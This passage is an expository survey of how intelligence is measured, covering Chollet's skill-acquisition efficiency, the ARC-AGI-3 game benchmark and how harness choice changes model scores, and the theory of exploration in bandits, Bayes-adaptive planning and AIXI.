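Legg and Hutter's measure does not depend on how an agent acquired its policy. Leike and Hutter note that an agent could score highly without needing to learn, by storing the best moves for the first part of every possible history, provided that later rewards count for little.

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, tries to exclude this kind of success. He argues that unlimited built-in knowledge or practice lets developers produce high skill at any number of tasks in a system that barely generalises. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, relative to its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise to those tasks. By this definition, if two systems have similar prior knowledge and experience, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent.

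*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses the idea as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire them. It adds that people can quantify these terms in different ways, which is the main difficulty with the proposal. If all 1,024 sequences of food locations in the corridor are equally likely at the start, specifying the right one takes 10 bits. The switching policy's built-in assumption that the food stays put cuts the possibilities to 2, which supplies 9 of those bits, and the first trial supplies the last. By this count, nearly all of the policy's skill is prior knowledge. But "the food stays put" is a short statement, so someone who started from Legg and Hutter's weights would count it as much less than 9 bits.

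Chollet's formula uses algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of description length, so it also depends on a reference machine. The formula is even harder to apply to a language model, because the model's training text covers a vast range of subjects and nobody can say how many bits of it are relevant to a particular puzzle.

A practical approach is to control prior knowledge instead of measuring it. Chollet proposes comparing machines with people on tasks that rely on similar basic knowledge. Each of his ARC-AGI puzzles, released in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. The puzzles require only ideas such as "object" and "inside", and each has a different rule, so memorising old answers should not help.

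This control can fail. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, reports that Google's Gemini 3 correctly translated the puzzles' numbers into colours, although its instructions mentioned neither the colour code nor the name of the test. The foundation takes this as a sign that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. A developer can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them, which leaves it much less to work out during the test.

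*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, though it treats such efficiency as one sign of intelligence. This is a fair objection to Chollet's use of the word "intelligence", but it doesn't affect his distinction between having a skill and being able to acquire one.

### A test with unfamiliar games

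ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning, and then win a series of levels that combine the mechanics in harder ways.

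The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition, and made both sets harder than the public games and different in kind. To check that two games were distinct, the developers compared the description lengths of their solutions. If one program could solve both games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

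The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a typical successful human needs $h$ actions for a level and the agent needs $a$, the agent's credit is $(h/a)^2$, with a cap on the extra credit for using fewer actions than the human. Taking twice as many actions as the human earns 25%, and ten times as many earns 1%, so blind trial and error scores badly even when it works. Thinking does not lower the score, because only moves that affect the game count as actions. Later levels carry more weight.

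The human figures come from nearly 500 members of the public, who played at a test centre in San Francisco. Each saw a game once, without training. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. According to the figures in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42%. All ten players finished one game, while only two of fourteen finished another. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. Until April 2026, ARC Prize used the second-best player instead, but it changed this because a lucky run could set the standard.

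Under the April scoring, the best model at the March release was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%. An agent could score about that much by finishing only the first level of one six-level game out of ten at human pace. Two newer models scored lower that spring, with 0.43% and 0.18% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16% for that model on 24 July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one test setup and 99.9% in another.

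### One model, two scores

A harness is the software that connects a model to a game. It passes each new frame to the model, sends the model's moves to the game and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories into summaries, using features OpenAI designed for the model.

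| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The higher score was reported more widely. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. With both models on that harness, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

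In July, OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the Standard harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the same games. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score for its model, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later found an effect in the same direction. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied at the time that a single setup without provider-specific settings makes comparisons fair.

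Erasing the switching policy's memory after every trial in the corridor makes it go left every time, because every trial looks like the first. Its mean score falls from 9.5 to 5, even though its rule is unchanged. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it plays, so anything it learns about a game has to be in its input on the next turn. The harness determines how much of the history that input includes. The ability to learn a new game is therefore a property of the model and its memory together.

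Most plausibly, Astra worked out the games itself and the Provider Adapter kept it from losing what it had worked out. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports critics who attribute Astra's record to heavy prompt optimisation. Some harnesses do contain a good part of the answer. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three public games, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game. On yet another game the same model scored 0.0% with or without it, as one would expect if the harness contained strategies that suited only some games. ARC Prize describes the Provider Adapter as preserving and condensing the model's own work, and Astra scored nearly 100% with it across 55 non-public games.

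The lower score still reveals a weakness, because to do well with the Standard harness a model has to foresee what it will need to know later and write it down. ARC Prize believes that a future system with general intelligence should be able to do this. The human testers didn't have to, because they kept their memories between moves, so the adapter seems the fairer basis for comparing Astra with people. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies.

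ARC Prize tested the adapter's features together, so it is unclear which one matters most. Preserved reasoning may not fully explain the gain. The score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none", which should leave little private reasoning to preserve.

Astra kept notes in a compact code of its own, recording the positions of objects, the rules of each mechanism and the next few moves. These notes are object-level world models, built during play. In a separate setup that let it run programs, Astra wrote a route-finder for a maze game, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program that checked its predictions against what happened. The checking program comes closer to a meta-level model, because its output shows the agent when its picture of the game is wrong.

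With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have grasped how a game works, although it had expected models to need much more exploration than people even when they succeeded. The foundation does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world.

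An action count also combines the moves a player makes to learn a game with the moves it makes once it knows what to do. ARC Prize separates the two for people by estimating the fewest actions a fully informed player would need and comparing that with the best first attempts. The difference is the number of extra moves needed to learn the game, which is a form of regret. A low count can mean that an agent chose its experiments well, or that it needed few because its training had already made the right guess likely. The benchmark does not count experience from before the game began.

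## Choosing between exploring and exploiting

An agent in an unfamiliar game has to decide how many moves to use to learn how the game works. If it has a prior over environments and a weight on future reward, it can in principle calculate the answer by working out how much reward an experiment would forgo and what it could do with each possible result.

### Beliefs as part of the state

Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, calls the search for the best learning strategy "a sort of meta-problem", because a strategy's merit is its expected reward across the environments the agent is likely to meet. As in dual control, the agent's situation includes its beliefs about the environment. A gambler who has seen a machine win nine times out of ten faces a different decision from one who has never seen the same machine played.

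The resulting problem is a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Each of its states is a pair $(s,b)$, where $s$ is the ordinary state of the environment and $b$ is the belief state, the agent's current posterior. The highest expected reward obtainable from such a pair satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation through the values of the situations that can follow it. When only the transitions are unknown, the equation is

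$$V^*(s,b) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,b)\, V^*(s',b') \right].$$

$P(s' \mid s,a,b)$ is the probability of reaching $s'$, averaged over all the environments the agent thinks possible, and $b'$ is the agent's posterior after seeing that transition. Without $b$, this would be the ordinary equation for a known environment, where an action's value depends on the reward it brings and the state it leads to. With $b$ included, the value also depends on what the agent will know afterwards.

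Bayes' rule determines $b'$ exactly, and the agent can often store its belief as a table of counts. Suppose an action has led from the hall to the kitchen three times and to the cellar once, and the agent began with one imaginary observation of each. The agent's probability for the kitchen is 4/6, and it can calculate that one more trip to the kitchen would raise this to 5/7.

A policy that maximises this value is Bayes-optimal. On average, it collects no more reward than would be possible if the environment were known from the start, and usually less, because it uses some actions to learn about the environment that could have been used to collect reward.

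### Exploration starts to pay at four pulls

A player has a fixed number of pulls to divide between two machines and does not discount future payouts. One machine is known to pay with probability 0.6. The other is new, and the player starts with a uniform prior over its probability of paying. As before, the expected payout of the new machine after $w$ wins in $n$ pulls is $(w+1)/(n+2)$.

With one pull left the choice is easy, because the known machine is worth 0.6 and the new one 0.5.

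With two left, trying the new machine earns 0.5 on average and then allows a better-informed last pull. A win raises the estimate to 2/3, so the player stays. A loss lowers it to 1/3, so the player switches to the known machine. The total is

$$0.5 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23 + \tfrac12\cdot 0.6 = 1.133,$$

while two pulls of the known machine give 1.2.

With three left, suppose the new machine wins first. The player pulls it again and expects 2/3. Another win, which has probability 2/3, brings the estimate to 3/4, and a loss brings it down to 1/2, in which case the last pull goes to the known machine. The two remaining pulls are therefore worth $\tfrac23 + \tfrac23\cdot\tfrac34 + \tfrac13\cdot 0.6 = 1.367$. If the first pull loses, the known machine gives 1.2 over the last two. Together,

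$$0.5 + \tfrac12\cdot 1.367 + \tfrac12\cdot 1.2 = 1.783,$$

just short of the 1.8 from three pulls of the known machine.

With four left, a first win leaves three pulls. The next one again pays 2/3 on average. If it wins, the estimate is 3/4 and the last two pulls are worth 1.5. If it loses, the estimate is 1/2 and the player earns 1.2 from the known machine. The three pulls are worth $\tfrac23 + \tfrac23\cdot 1.5 + \tfrac13\cdot 1.2 = 2.067$. After a first loss they are worth 1.8. This time

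$$0.5 + \tfrac12\cdot 2.067 + \tfrac12\cdot 1.8 = 2.433,$$

which beats 2.4.

| Pulls left | Known machine throughout | New machine first | Gain on later pulls from the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.133 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.783 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.433 | 0.133 |

The first trial always reduces expected reward by 0.1, the difference between 0.6 and 0.5. The gain on later pulls grows as more of them remain, and exceeds 0.1 once four remain. The value of the later pulls already includes the benefit of exploring, so the calculation has no separate bonus for curiosity. Adding one would count that benefit twice.

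A Bayes-optimal player can still end up with the worse machine. With four pulls left, it gives up on the new machine after a single loss, even though there is a 16% chance that this machine pays more than 0.6, because it would expect to lose more by testing the machine further than it would gain. The calculation also depends on the prior, and some priors stop an agent from ever exploring.

### The Gittins index

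With many unknown machines, the calculation has to track a belief about each of them at once. Ten machines with a hundred possible beliefs each have $100^{10}$ combinations. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins proved that a player who discounts the future at a constant rate can avoid this by giving each machine a score of its own and always playing the machine with the highest score. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues give the score as

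$$G(b) = \sup_{\tau \ge 1} \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t r_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\right]},$$

where $b$ is the belief about that machine and $\tau$ is a rule for when to stop playing it. The fraction is the average reward per pull until stopping, with later pulls discounted, and the index is the highest average that any stopping rule achieves.

For the new machine, stopping after one pull gives an average of 0.5. A better rule is to play until the first loss, because the player then leaves bad machines quickly and stays with good ones. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this rule gives about 0.68, and the best rule gives about 0.70. A player with that discount factor should try the new machine unless the known one pays more than 0.70. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the index is 0.56, so the player should stay with the machine that pays 0.6.

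*The Gittins Index* (2025) describes scoring each slot machine by comparing its uncertain payouts with a certain equivalent. The score is the guaranteed payout at which the agent would be indifferent between the two. To compute it, the agent must represent its full posterior for that machine and how more pulls would change that posterior. Choosing machines by these scores gives the agent the highest possible expected discounted reward.

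That result holds only if playing one machine reveals nothing about the others and machines do not change while nobody plays them. It also fails in general when an action moves the agent to a new state with different options. Tor Lattimore calls the setting the "miraculous case". *The Gittins Index* quotes this phrase, then shows that policies based on the index also perform well in some problems where they are not optimal, such as managing queues. Duff and Barto had earlier proposed a similar use of the index in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, where slot-machine problems approximate small parts of a larger decision process.

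### Upper confidence bounds

Most practical rules do not look ahead. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) compares several of these rules using the example of an agent choosing among three machines. The agent has won 600 times in 1,000 pulls on the first machine, 400 times in 1,000 on the second, and twice in five on the third.

A greedy agent will probably play the 60% machine forever and never learn whether the barely tried one is better. A common remedy is to choose a machine at random on a small fraction of pulls. These random pulls test the 40% machine as often as the barely tried one, although the 40% machine has almost no chance of being the best.

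An upper confidence bound directs the trials better. After playing every machine once, the agent plays the one with the highest

$$\bar r_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}},$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the average reward from machine $a$, $n_a$ is the number of times the agent has played it and $t$ is the number of pulls so far. The second term is large for a machine with few pulls, so the rule is optimistic about whatever it has hardly tried. If the optimism is justified, the agent earns more. If not, the pulls bring the score down.

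After these 2,005 pulls, the 60% machine scores 0.72, the 40% machine 0.52 and the barely tried machine 2.14. A payout probability can't exceed 1, so the score of 2.14 shows how loose the bound is for small samples. If the barely tried machine kept paying out 40% of the time, the agent would pull it roughly 140 more times before returning to the 60% machine.

The rule needs an average and a count for each machine, but no prior or forecast of future beliefs. For any fixed set of payout probabilities, its expected regret is guaranteed to grow no faster than in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pulls, which only doubles between a thousand pulls and a million. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins had shown in 1985 that regret can't grow more slowly than this under any rule that does well on every set of machines. A Bayesian version, Bayes-UCB, replaces the formula with a high quantile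 of the posterior. This estimate of the payout probability is still optimistic but never exceeds 1.

### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed another rule in 1933, for allocating patients between two treatments. The agent draws one payout probability for each machine at random from its posterior, then plays the machine with the highest draw. Russo and colleagues say people often miss that the agent draws a payout probability, not a win or loss.

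The rule plays each machine with a probability equal to the agent's belief that it is the best. In the three-machine example with uniform priors, it plays the 60% machine 82% of the time, the barely tried one 18% of the time and the 40% machine almost never. The agent needs a posterior it can draw from, but it doesn't have to predict how that posterior will change.

Thompson sampling ignores how many pulls remain, so it can explore too much when few are left. Under a uniform prior, the new machine has a 0.4 probability of paying more than the known machine's average of 0.6. Thompson sampling therefore tries it with probability 0.4 even if only one pull remains, when learning about the machine is no longer useful. Over four pulls it earns 2.33 on average, less than the 2.4 of a player who never explores. Russo and colleagues describe a gambler waiting for friends to finish a game elsewhere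 in the casino. If the friends will probably arrive before the gambler could try every machine, it is better to stay with a good one than to keep looking for the best.

*Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) shows that Thompson sampling's expected regret after $T$ pulls across $N$ machines is at most a constant times $\sqrt{NT\ln T}$, so the average regret per pull shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

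A newer guarantee also holds for short periods. Sellke and Valiant (2026), in *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes*, count how often the agent plays a machine other than the best one. They prove that, on average over the prior, Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many of these mistakes as any other policy. Sudipto Guha and Kamesh Munagala had conjectured this in 2014 and proved it for two machines. Sellke and Valiant credit the general proof to an early version of GPT-5.6.

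A single pull shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose one of two machines has a 99% chance of being the better one. A player who picks it is wrong 1% of the time. Thompson sampling picks it 99% of the time and the other machine 1% of the time. It is wrong if it picks the likelier machine when the other is better, or the other machine when the likelier one is better. Each of these errors has probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, so Thompson sampling is wrong 1.98% of the time.

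The bound limits the number of mistakes, though, and gives little information about reward, because choosing a machine 0.001 worse than the best counts as much as choosing one 0.5 worse. Like the Gittins theorem, it also holds only if the machines are independent and change only when someone plays them.

### Information that changes no decision

Actions are not independent when the result of one gives information about another. Russo and colleagues construct a case with $k$ ordinary actions, one of which pays 1 and the rest nothing. An extra action pays $1/(2\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the number of the winning action. This extra action never pays more than 1/2, but the agent can work out from its payout which action wins.

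Thompson sampling never chooses the revealing action, because that action is not the best one in any plausible environment. It tries the ordinary actions one at a time. With 100 ordinary actions, it makes 49.5 mistakes on average, although using the revealing action once would have identified the best one. An optimistic rule that considered only each action's possible reward would not choose the revealing action either.

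To see the point of such an action an agent has to put a value on information. One candidate is information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty measured in bits. Another is the value of information, the expected improvement in the decisions that follow. If $V(b)$ is the best expected reward from the remaining decisions under belief $b$, and $b_o$ is the belief after result $o$, the value of seeing the result is

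$$\sum_o P(o)\,V(b_o) - V(b).$$

An observation can have positive information gain but zero value of information. One pull of the new machine with a uniform prior gives about 0.28 bits about its payout probability, however many pulls are left. The value of those bits, shown in the last column of the table above, rises from zero when no decisions remain to 0.133 when three remain. All of that value comes from a win, which changes the player's choice. After a loss, the player takes the known machine, as they would have with no information.

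Suppose a slot machine pays the same amount on every pull, either 0.1 or 0.5 with equal probability. One pull provides a full bit of information and removes all uncertainty about the machine. If another machine pays 0.6 on average, that bit has no value for choosing between them, because the other machine is better in either case. An agent that rewarded itself for information gain would still pull the first machine.

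No experiment can be worth more than learning the new machine's exact payout probability. With that knowledge, the player could always pick the better machine and would earn 0.68 per pull on average instead of 0.6. With three pulls to come, this perfect information is worth 0.24, and one trial pull, worth 0.133, provides a little over half of that value. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe a heuristic by Richard Dearden and others that adds the value of perfect information to each action's expected reward. The heuristic considers only one step of learning at a time, so it can undervalue information that is useful only in combination with other information.

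### Why exact planning is out of reach

The Bellman equation over states and beliefs accounts for all of this, but it is hard to solve. If any of $|S|$ states can follow any other, each step multiplies the number of reachable pairs of state and belief by $|S|$. With ten states, ten steps lead to ten billion pairs.

One way around this is to sample. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, introduce an algorithm, BAMCP, that builds a tree of possible futures from the agent's present situation. Each simulation goes as follows:

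1. Draw an environment from the current posterior, filling in each of its transition probabilities only when the simulation needs it.
2. Play through the tree as if that environment were the true one, choosing actions by an upper-confidence rule that favours branches which look good or which few simulations have visited.
3. On leaving the explored part of the tree, continue with a simple policy to estimate the remaining reward.
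4. Update the average reward of every action taken on the way.

The method is fast because no individual simulation applies Bayes' rule. The effect of learning appears only in averages over many simulations. If a thousand simulations each draw a payout probability from the uniform prior and pull the new machine once, about 500 will win, mostly those that drew high probabilities. Among these, a second pull wins two times in three on average, which is exactly the updated estimate after one win. The branches of the tree therefore sort the sampled environments as Bayes' rule would.

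BAMCP finds the Bayes-optimal action if it can run unlimited simulations. With about a second of planning per step, it scored 32.7 on a grid task and 965 in a maze, while the best competing methods scored 21.8 and 818. The 818 figure came from an earlier publication that gave no planning times. On the easiest task, the leading methods scored about the same.

One rival method plans with the average model and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Guez and colleagues observe that its early behaviour depends heavily on the exact size of the bonus, and that detailed prior knowledge is hard to turn into a bonus. For example, someone who knows that rewards lie along certain rows of a grid can express that in a prior but not in a count of visits.

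Thompson sampling is an approximation that needs less computation. The agent draws a whole environment from its posterior, works out the best policy for it and follows that policy. How long it keeps the same draw is crucial. Russo and colleagues describe a corridor that the agent enters in the middle. There is a reward at one end, but the agent doesn't know which. If it draws a new environment at every step, it keeps changing direction and wanders at random. With each end 20 steps away and 20 steps per attempt, its chance of reaching either one is about 1 in 500,000. If it keeps the same draw for the whole attempt, it walks straight to one end and learns which end has the reward. Taking a consistent sequence of actions to reach an informative observation several steps away is usually called deep exploration.

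All these methods use extra computation to make better choices, but the Bellman equation doesn't account for how much computation they use or how much it improves those choices. They also need a posterior the agent can sample from. A network trained on many environments can learn to approximate the Bayes-optimal policy directly, without the search or an explicit posterior.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

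An agent that learns its world model with a neural network usually cannot compute a posterior over environments. A common substitute is an ensemble of networks that start from different random weights and train on the same prediction task. Their predictions should agree where data is plentiful but can differ where it is scarce, so the spread of the predictions serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

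In simple cases, the models in an ensemble can be exact samples from the posterior. Russo and colleagues show this for a reward that depends linearly on the action. They start each model from a random draw from the prior and add random noise to the rewards it learns from. For a fixed sequence of actions, each trained model is then a draw from the posterior. With neural networks this is only an approximation, but in their simulations an agent that picked one of 30 networks at random on each step and acted on its predictions did better than the best-tuned schedule of random exploration. Smaller ensembles made the agent greedier, which helped in the short run but led it to settle on an action too early.

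Disagreement between networks has an advantage over prediction error as a signal for exploration when outcomes are random. The error in predicting a fair coin flip never goes away, so an agent that seeks out errors may keep flipping the coin forever. Networks that predict the average result all converge on one half, so their disagreement disappears.

*Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses disagreement for two purposes. It builds on DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model from images and then trains its policy on rollouts, sequences of events that the model generates. Because the model's predictions go wrong in situations unlike its data, the agent can learn from events that could never happen. The "knowledge boundary" is the edge of the region where the predictions are reliable.

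Liu and colleagues locate it with five small networks that predict a compressed version of the next observation from the current state and action. The uncertainty is the variance of their predictions,

$$u(s,a) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\lVert f_k(s,a) - \bar f(s,a)\right\rVert^2,$$

with $K=5$ and $\bar f$ as their mean. First, the agent receives a multiple of $u$ as extra reward, which draws it towards situations its model cannot yet predict. Second, a filter removes untrustworthy rollouts before the policy learns from them. It flags a step if $u$ is more than two standard deviations above the average for rollouts of that length, and discards the rollout if at least a quarter of its steps have flags. The comparison with equally long rollouts matters because uncertainty normally rises as the model predicts further ahead. A version with one average for all steps did worse.

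In a simulated motorway drive, the agent travelled 502 metres on average, compared with 391 for DreamerV3 and 426 for the best other method. On six simulated robot tasks, it averaged 608 points, compared with 457 for DreamerV3 and 542 for the next-best method, though other methods scored higher on two of the six. It had the best score in four of five Atari games with limited practice, and did better than the other methods in mazes that test memory.

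Each of these averages comes from five training runs, and the choice of tasks makes an improvement over DreamerV3 more likely. Liu and colleagues chose Atari games where DreamerV3 struggles, and robot tasks where it does much worse from images than from direct measurements of the robot's body. On the motorway, the agent steered and braked less than any of the agents it was compared with, but its crash intensity was 3,064, compared with 2,449 for DreamerV3. That may only be because it drove farther. If crash intensity accumulates over a drive, the two agents have almost the same crash intensity per metre.

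Adding either the exploration reward or the filter to DreamerV3 improved its performance on the driving task, and adding both worked best. Using more than five networks brought little further gain. The filter is more unusual than the reward because it uses uncertainty to select what the policy learns from, while every rule so far used it to select what to try.

The exploration reward is a bonus that a Bayes-optimal agent would not need. It depends on how much the networks currently disagree, regardless of whether a better prediction would help the agent. For example, a driving agent that can predict the road but not the clouds would be rewarded for watching the sky. This distraction is temporary because the bonus fades once the networks agree. However, five networks with the same design and data can agree on a wrong prediction. The agent then gets no bonus for revisiting the situation and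 does not discard rollouts that contain the error.

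## Where exploration fails: bad priors, irreversible mistakes and missing hypotheses

A Bayes-optimal agent tries something new only if, according to its prior, the expected benefit outweighs the expected loss. If the prior is bad enough, the agent never runs the trial that would correct it. Theorists have studied this problem mainly through AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI appears to assume as little as an agent can, because it considers every environment whose probabilities a program can compute.

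AIXI predicts with a weighted mixture of all these environments,

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t}),$$

where $a_{1:t}$ are its first $t$ actions and $e_{1:t}$ the observations and rewards that follow them. The weights favour simple environments, as in Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure. AIXI then follows whichever policy has the highest expected discounted reward under $\xi$. No program can carry out this calculation, so AIXI is a theoretical standard and nobody can build it.

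AIXI learns to predict the rewards its own behaviour brings, but Leike and Hutter point out that this doesn't extend to actions it never takes. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would eventually do as well, on average over time, as the best policy in any computable environment. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by showing that in some environments AIXI stops exploring too soon.

### A threat that the agent never tests

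Suppose one slot machine pays 10% of the time and another pays 90%. An agent could have a prior that keeps it at the first machine forever.

To build one, Leike and Hutter pick a policy, such as "always play the first machine", and add a hypothesis $\nu$ about what happens to an agent that departs from it. As long as the agent follows the policy, $\nu$ makes the same predictions as the ordinary mixture $\xi$. After the first departure, every reward is zero forever. The new prior is

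$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

which they call a dogmatic prior. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the threat has about 99% of the weight and everything else shares the remaining 1%.

On a value scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means always winning, staying at the first machine is worth 0.1 once the agent has learned how often it pays. Trying the second machine is worth at most 0.0099, even if every hypothesis in the remaining 1% predicted a win on every pull afterwards. So the agent stays. While it stays, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same results, so Bayes' rule leaves the 99% unchanged. The agent loses an expected 0.8 per pull forever, although a single win on the second machine would refute the threat.

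Leike and Hutter prove this for every computable policy and every $\varepsilon$ above zero. The agent departs from the policy only if it expects the policy to earn less than $\varepsilon$, and so has almost nothing to lose. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. An agent that cares only about its next reward avoids this problem, because it ignores any predicted losses after that.

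With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the rigged reference machine needs only about seven extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary one. Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior", which makes all policies look equally good to an agent that lives for $m$ steps. It scrambles the agent's actions with $m$ random bits, so its shortest program is longer than $m$ bits. For a lifetime of a million steps, this prior is easy to dismiss as unnatural, but the rigged machine is harder to dismiss because it needs only about seven extra bits.

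These results undermine the senses in which researchers had called AIXI optimal. AIXI is guaranteed the top score on Legg and Hutter's measure only when the measure uses AIXI's own reference machine. Hutter had also proved AIXI Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property, even one that does nothing, because any rival to a given policy does worse in some computable environment. That environment leads to a point where the two policies act differently, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent acts as the given policy does and 0 forever if it acts as the rival does.

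Someone who is 99% sure that a button ends everything should not press it, so AIXI acts optimally at the first machine, given its prior. Leike and Hutter accept this when they call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of a research programme on the mathematics of intelligent agents, argues that this kind of optimality isn't enough. A Bayes-optimal agent does well on average over many possible universes, but we only observe one. On this view, a theory of learning should also guarantee that the agent learns to act well in each environment it might be in.

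Exploration can end early even under a prior that wasn't designed to stop it. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) tested rough approximations of these idealised agents in small mazes containing reward dispensers. In a maze of 20 by 20 tiles, the Bayesian agent explored widely, then settled at a mediocre dispenser without finding a better one. In smaller mazes, it practically stopped exploring after about 150 steps, but its planner looked only six steps ahead there, so short-sighted planning may explain the result as much as the prior does.

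### Exploring forever, but less and less

The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, worked out how much such an agent can hope to achieve. Let $V^*_\mu(h_t)$ be the best value available in environment $\mu$ after the history $h_t$, and $V^\pi_\mu(h_t)$ the value that policy $\pi$ gets from there. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class,

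$$V^*_\mu(h_t)-V^\pi_\mu(h_t)\;\to\;0,$$

and weakly asymptotically optimal if only the average of this gap over time has to vanish,

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[V^*_\mu(h_t)-V^\pi_\mu(h_t)\right]\;\to\;0.$$

A weakly optimal agent may go on making bad mistakes forever, provided that they become rare enough.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no policy is strongly optimal for the class of all deterministic computable environments, under any computable discounting. Suppose an agent can press "up", which pays 0.5, or "down", which pays nothing. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each press of "down" puts the agent's value at least 0.05 below the optimum, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop pressing it. But in another computable environment, "down" starts to pay 1 right after the agent's last press. The agent sees the same results in both environments, so it keeps pressing "up" and misses half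 the available reward forever.

Weak optimality is possible under ordinary discounting. Lattimore and Hutter's agent usually acts as though it is in the first environment on a fixed list that fits everything it has seen. At step $t$, with probability $1/t$, it starts a burst of random actions that lasts about $\log t$ steps. If the logarithm is natural, the agent spends roughly a hundred of its first million steps exploring. It never stops starting new bursts, and they have to get longer because some rewards appear only after a long unbroken sequence of the right actions.

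This agent is uncomputable, like AIXI, and no computable deterministic policy can replace it, because an environment can run a copy of any such policy and reward only the actions the policy doesn't choose. Lattimore and Hutter reply that the real world is rarely so adversarial, and that the argument might not apply to an agent with access to true randomness. If the discount function makes an agent look further ahead in proportion to its age, the agent may need bursts of exploration as long as its whole life so far. Lattimore and Hutter give a discount function of this kind for which no policy is even weakly optimal.

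Two Bayesian agents, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, also achieve weak optimality. BayesExp behaves like AIXI until the expected information gain from exploring exceeds a threshold. It then seeks only information for one effective horizon, the number of steps that contain nearly all of the discounted reward (29 steps for 95% of it, with $\gamma=0.9$). Thompson sampling draws a whole environment from the agent's posterior and follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon before drawing again.

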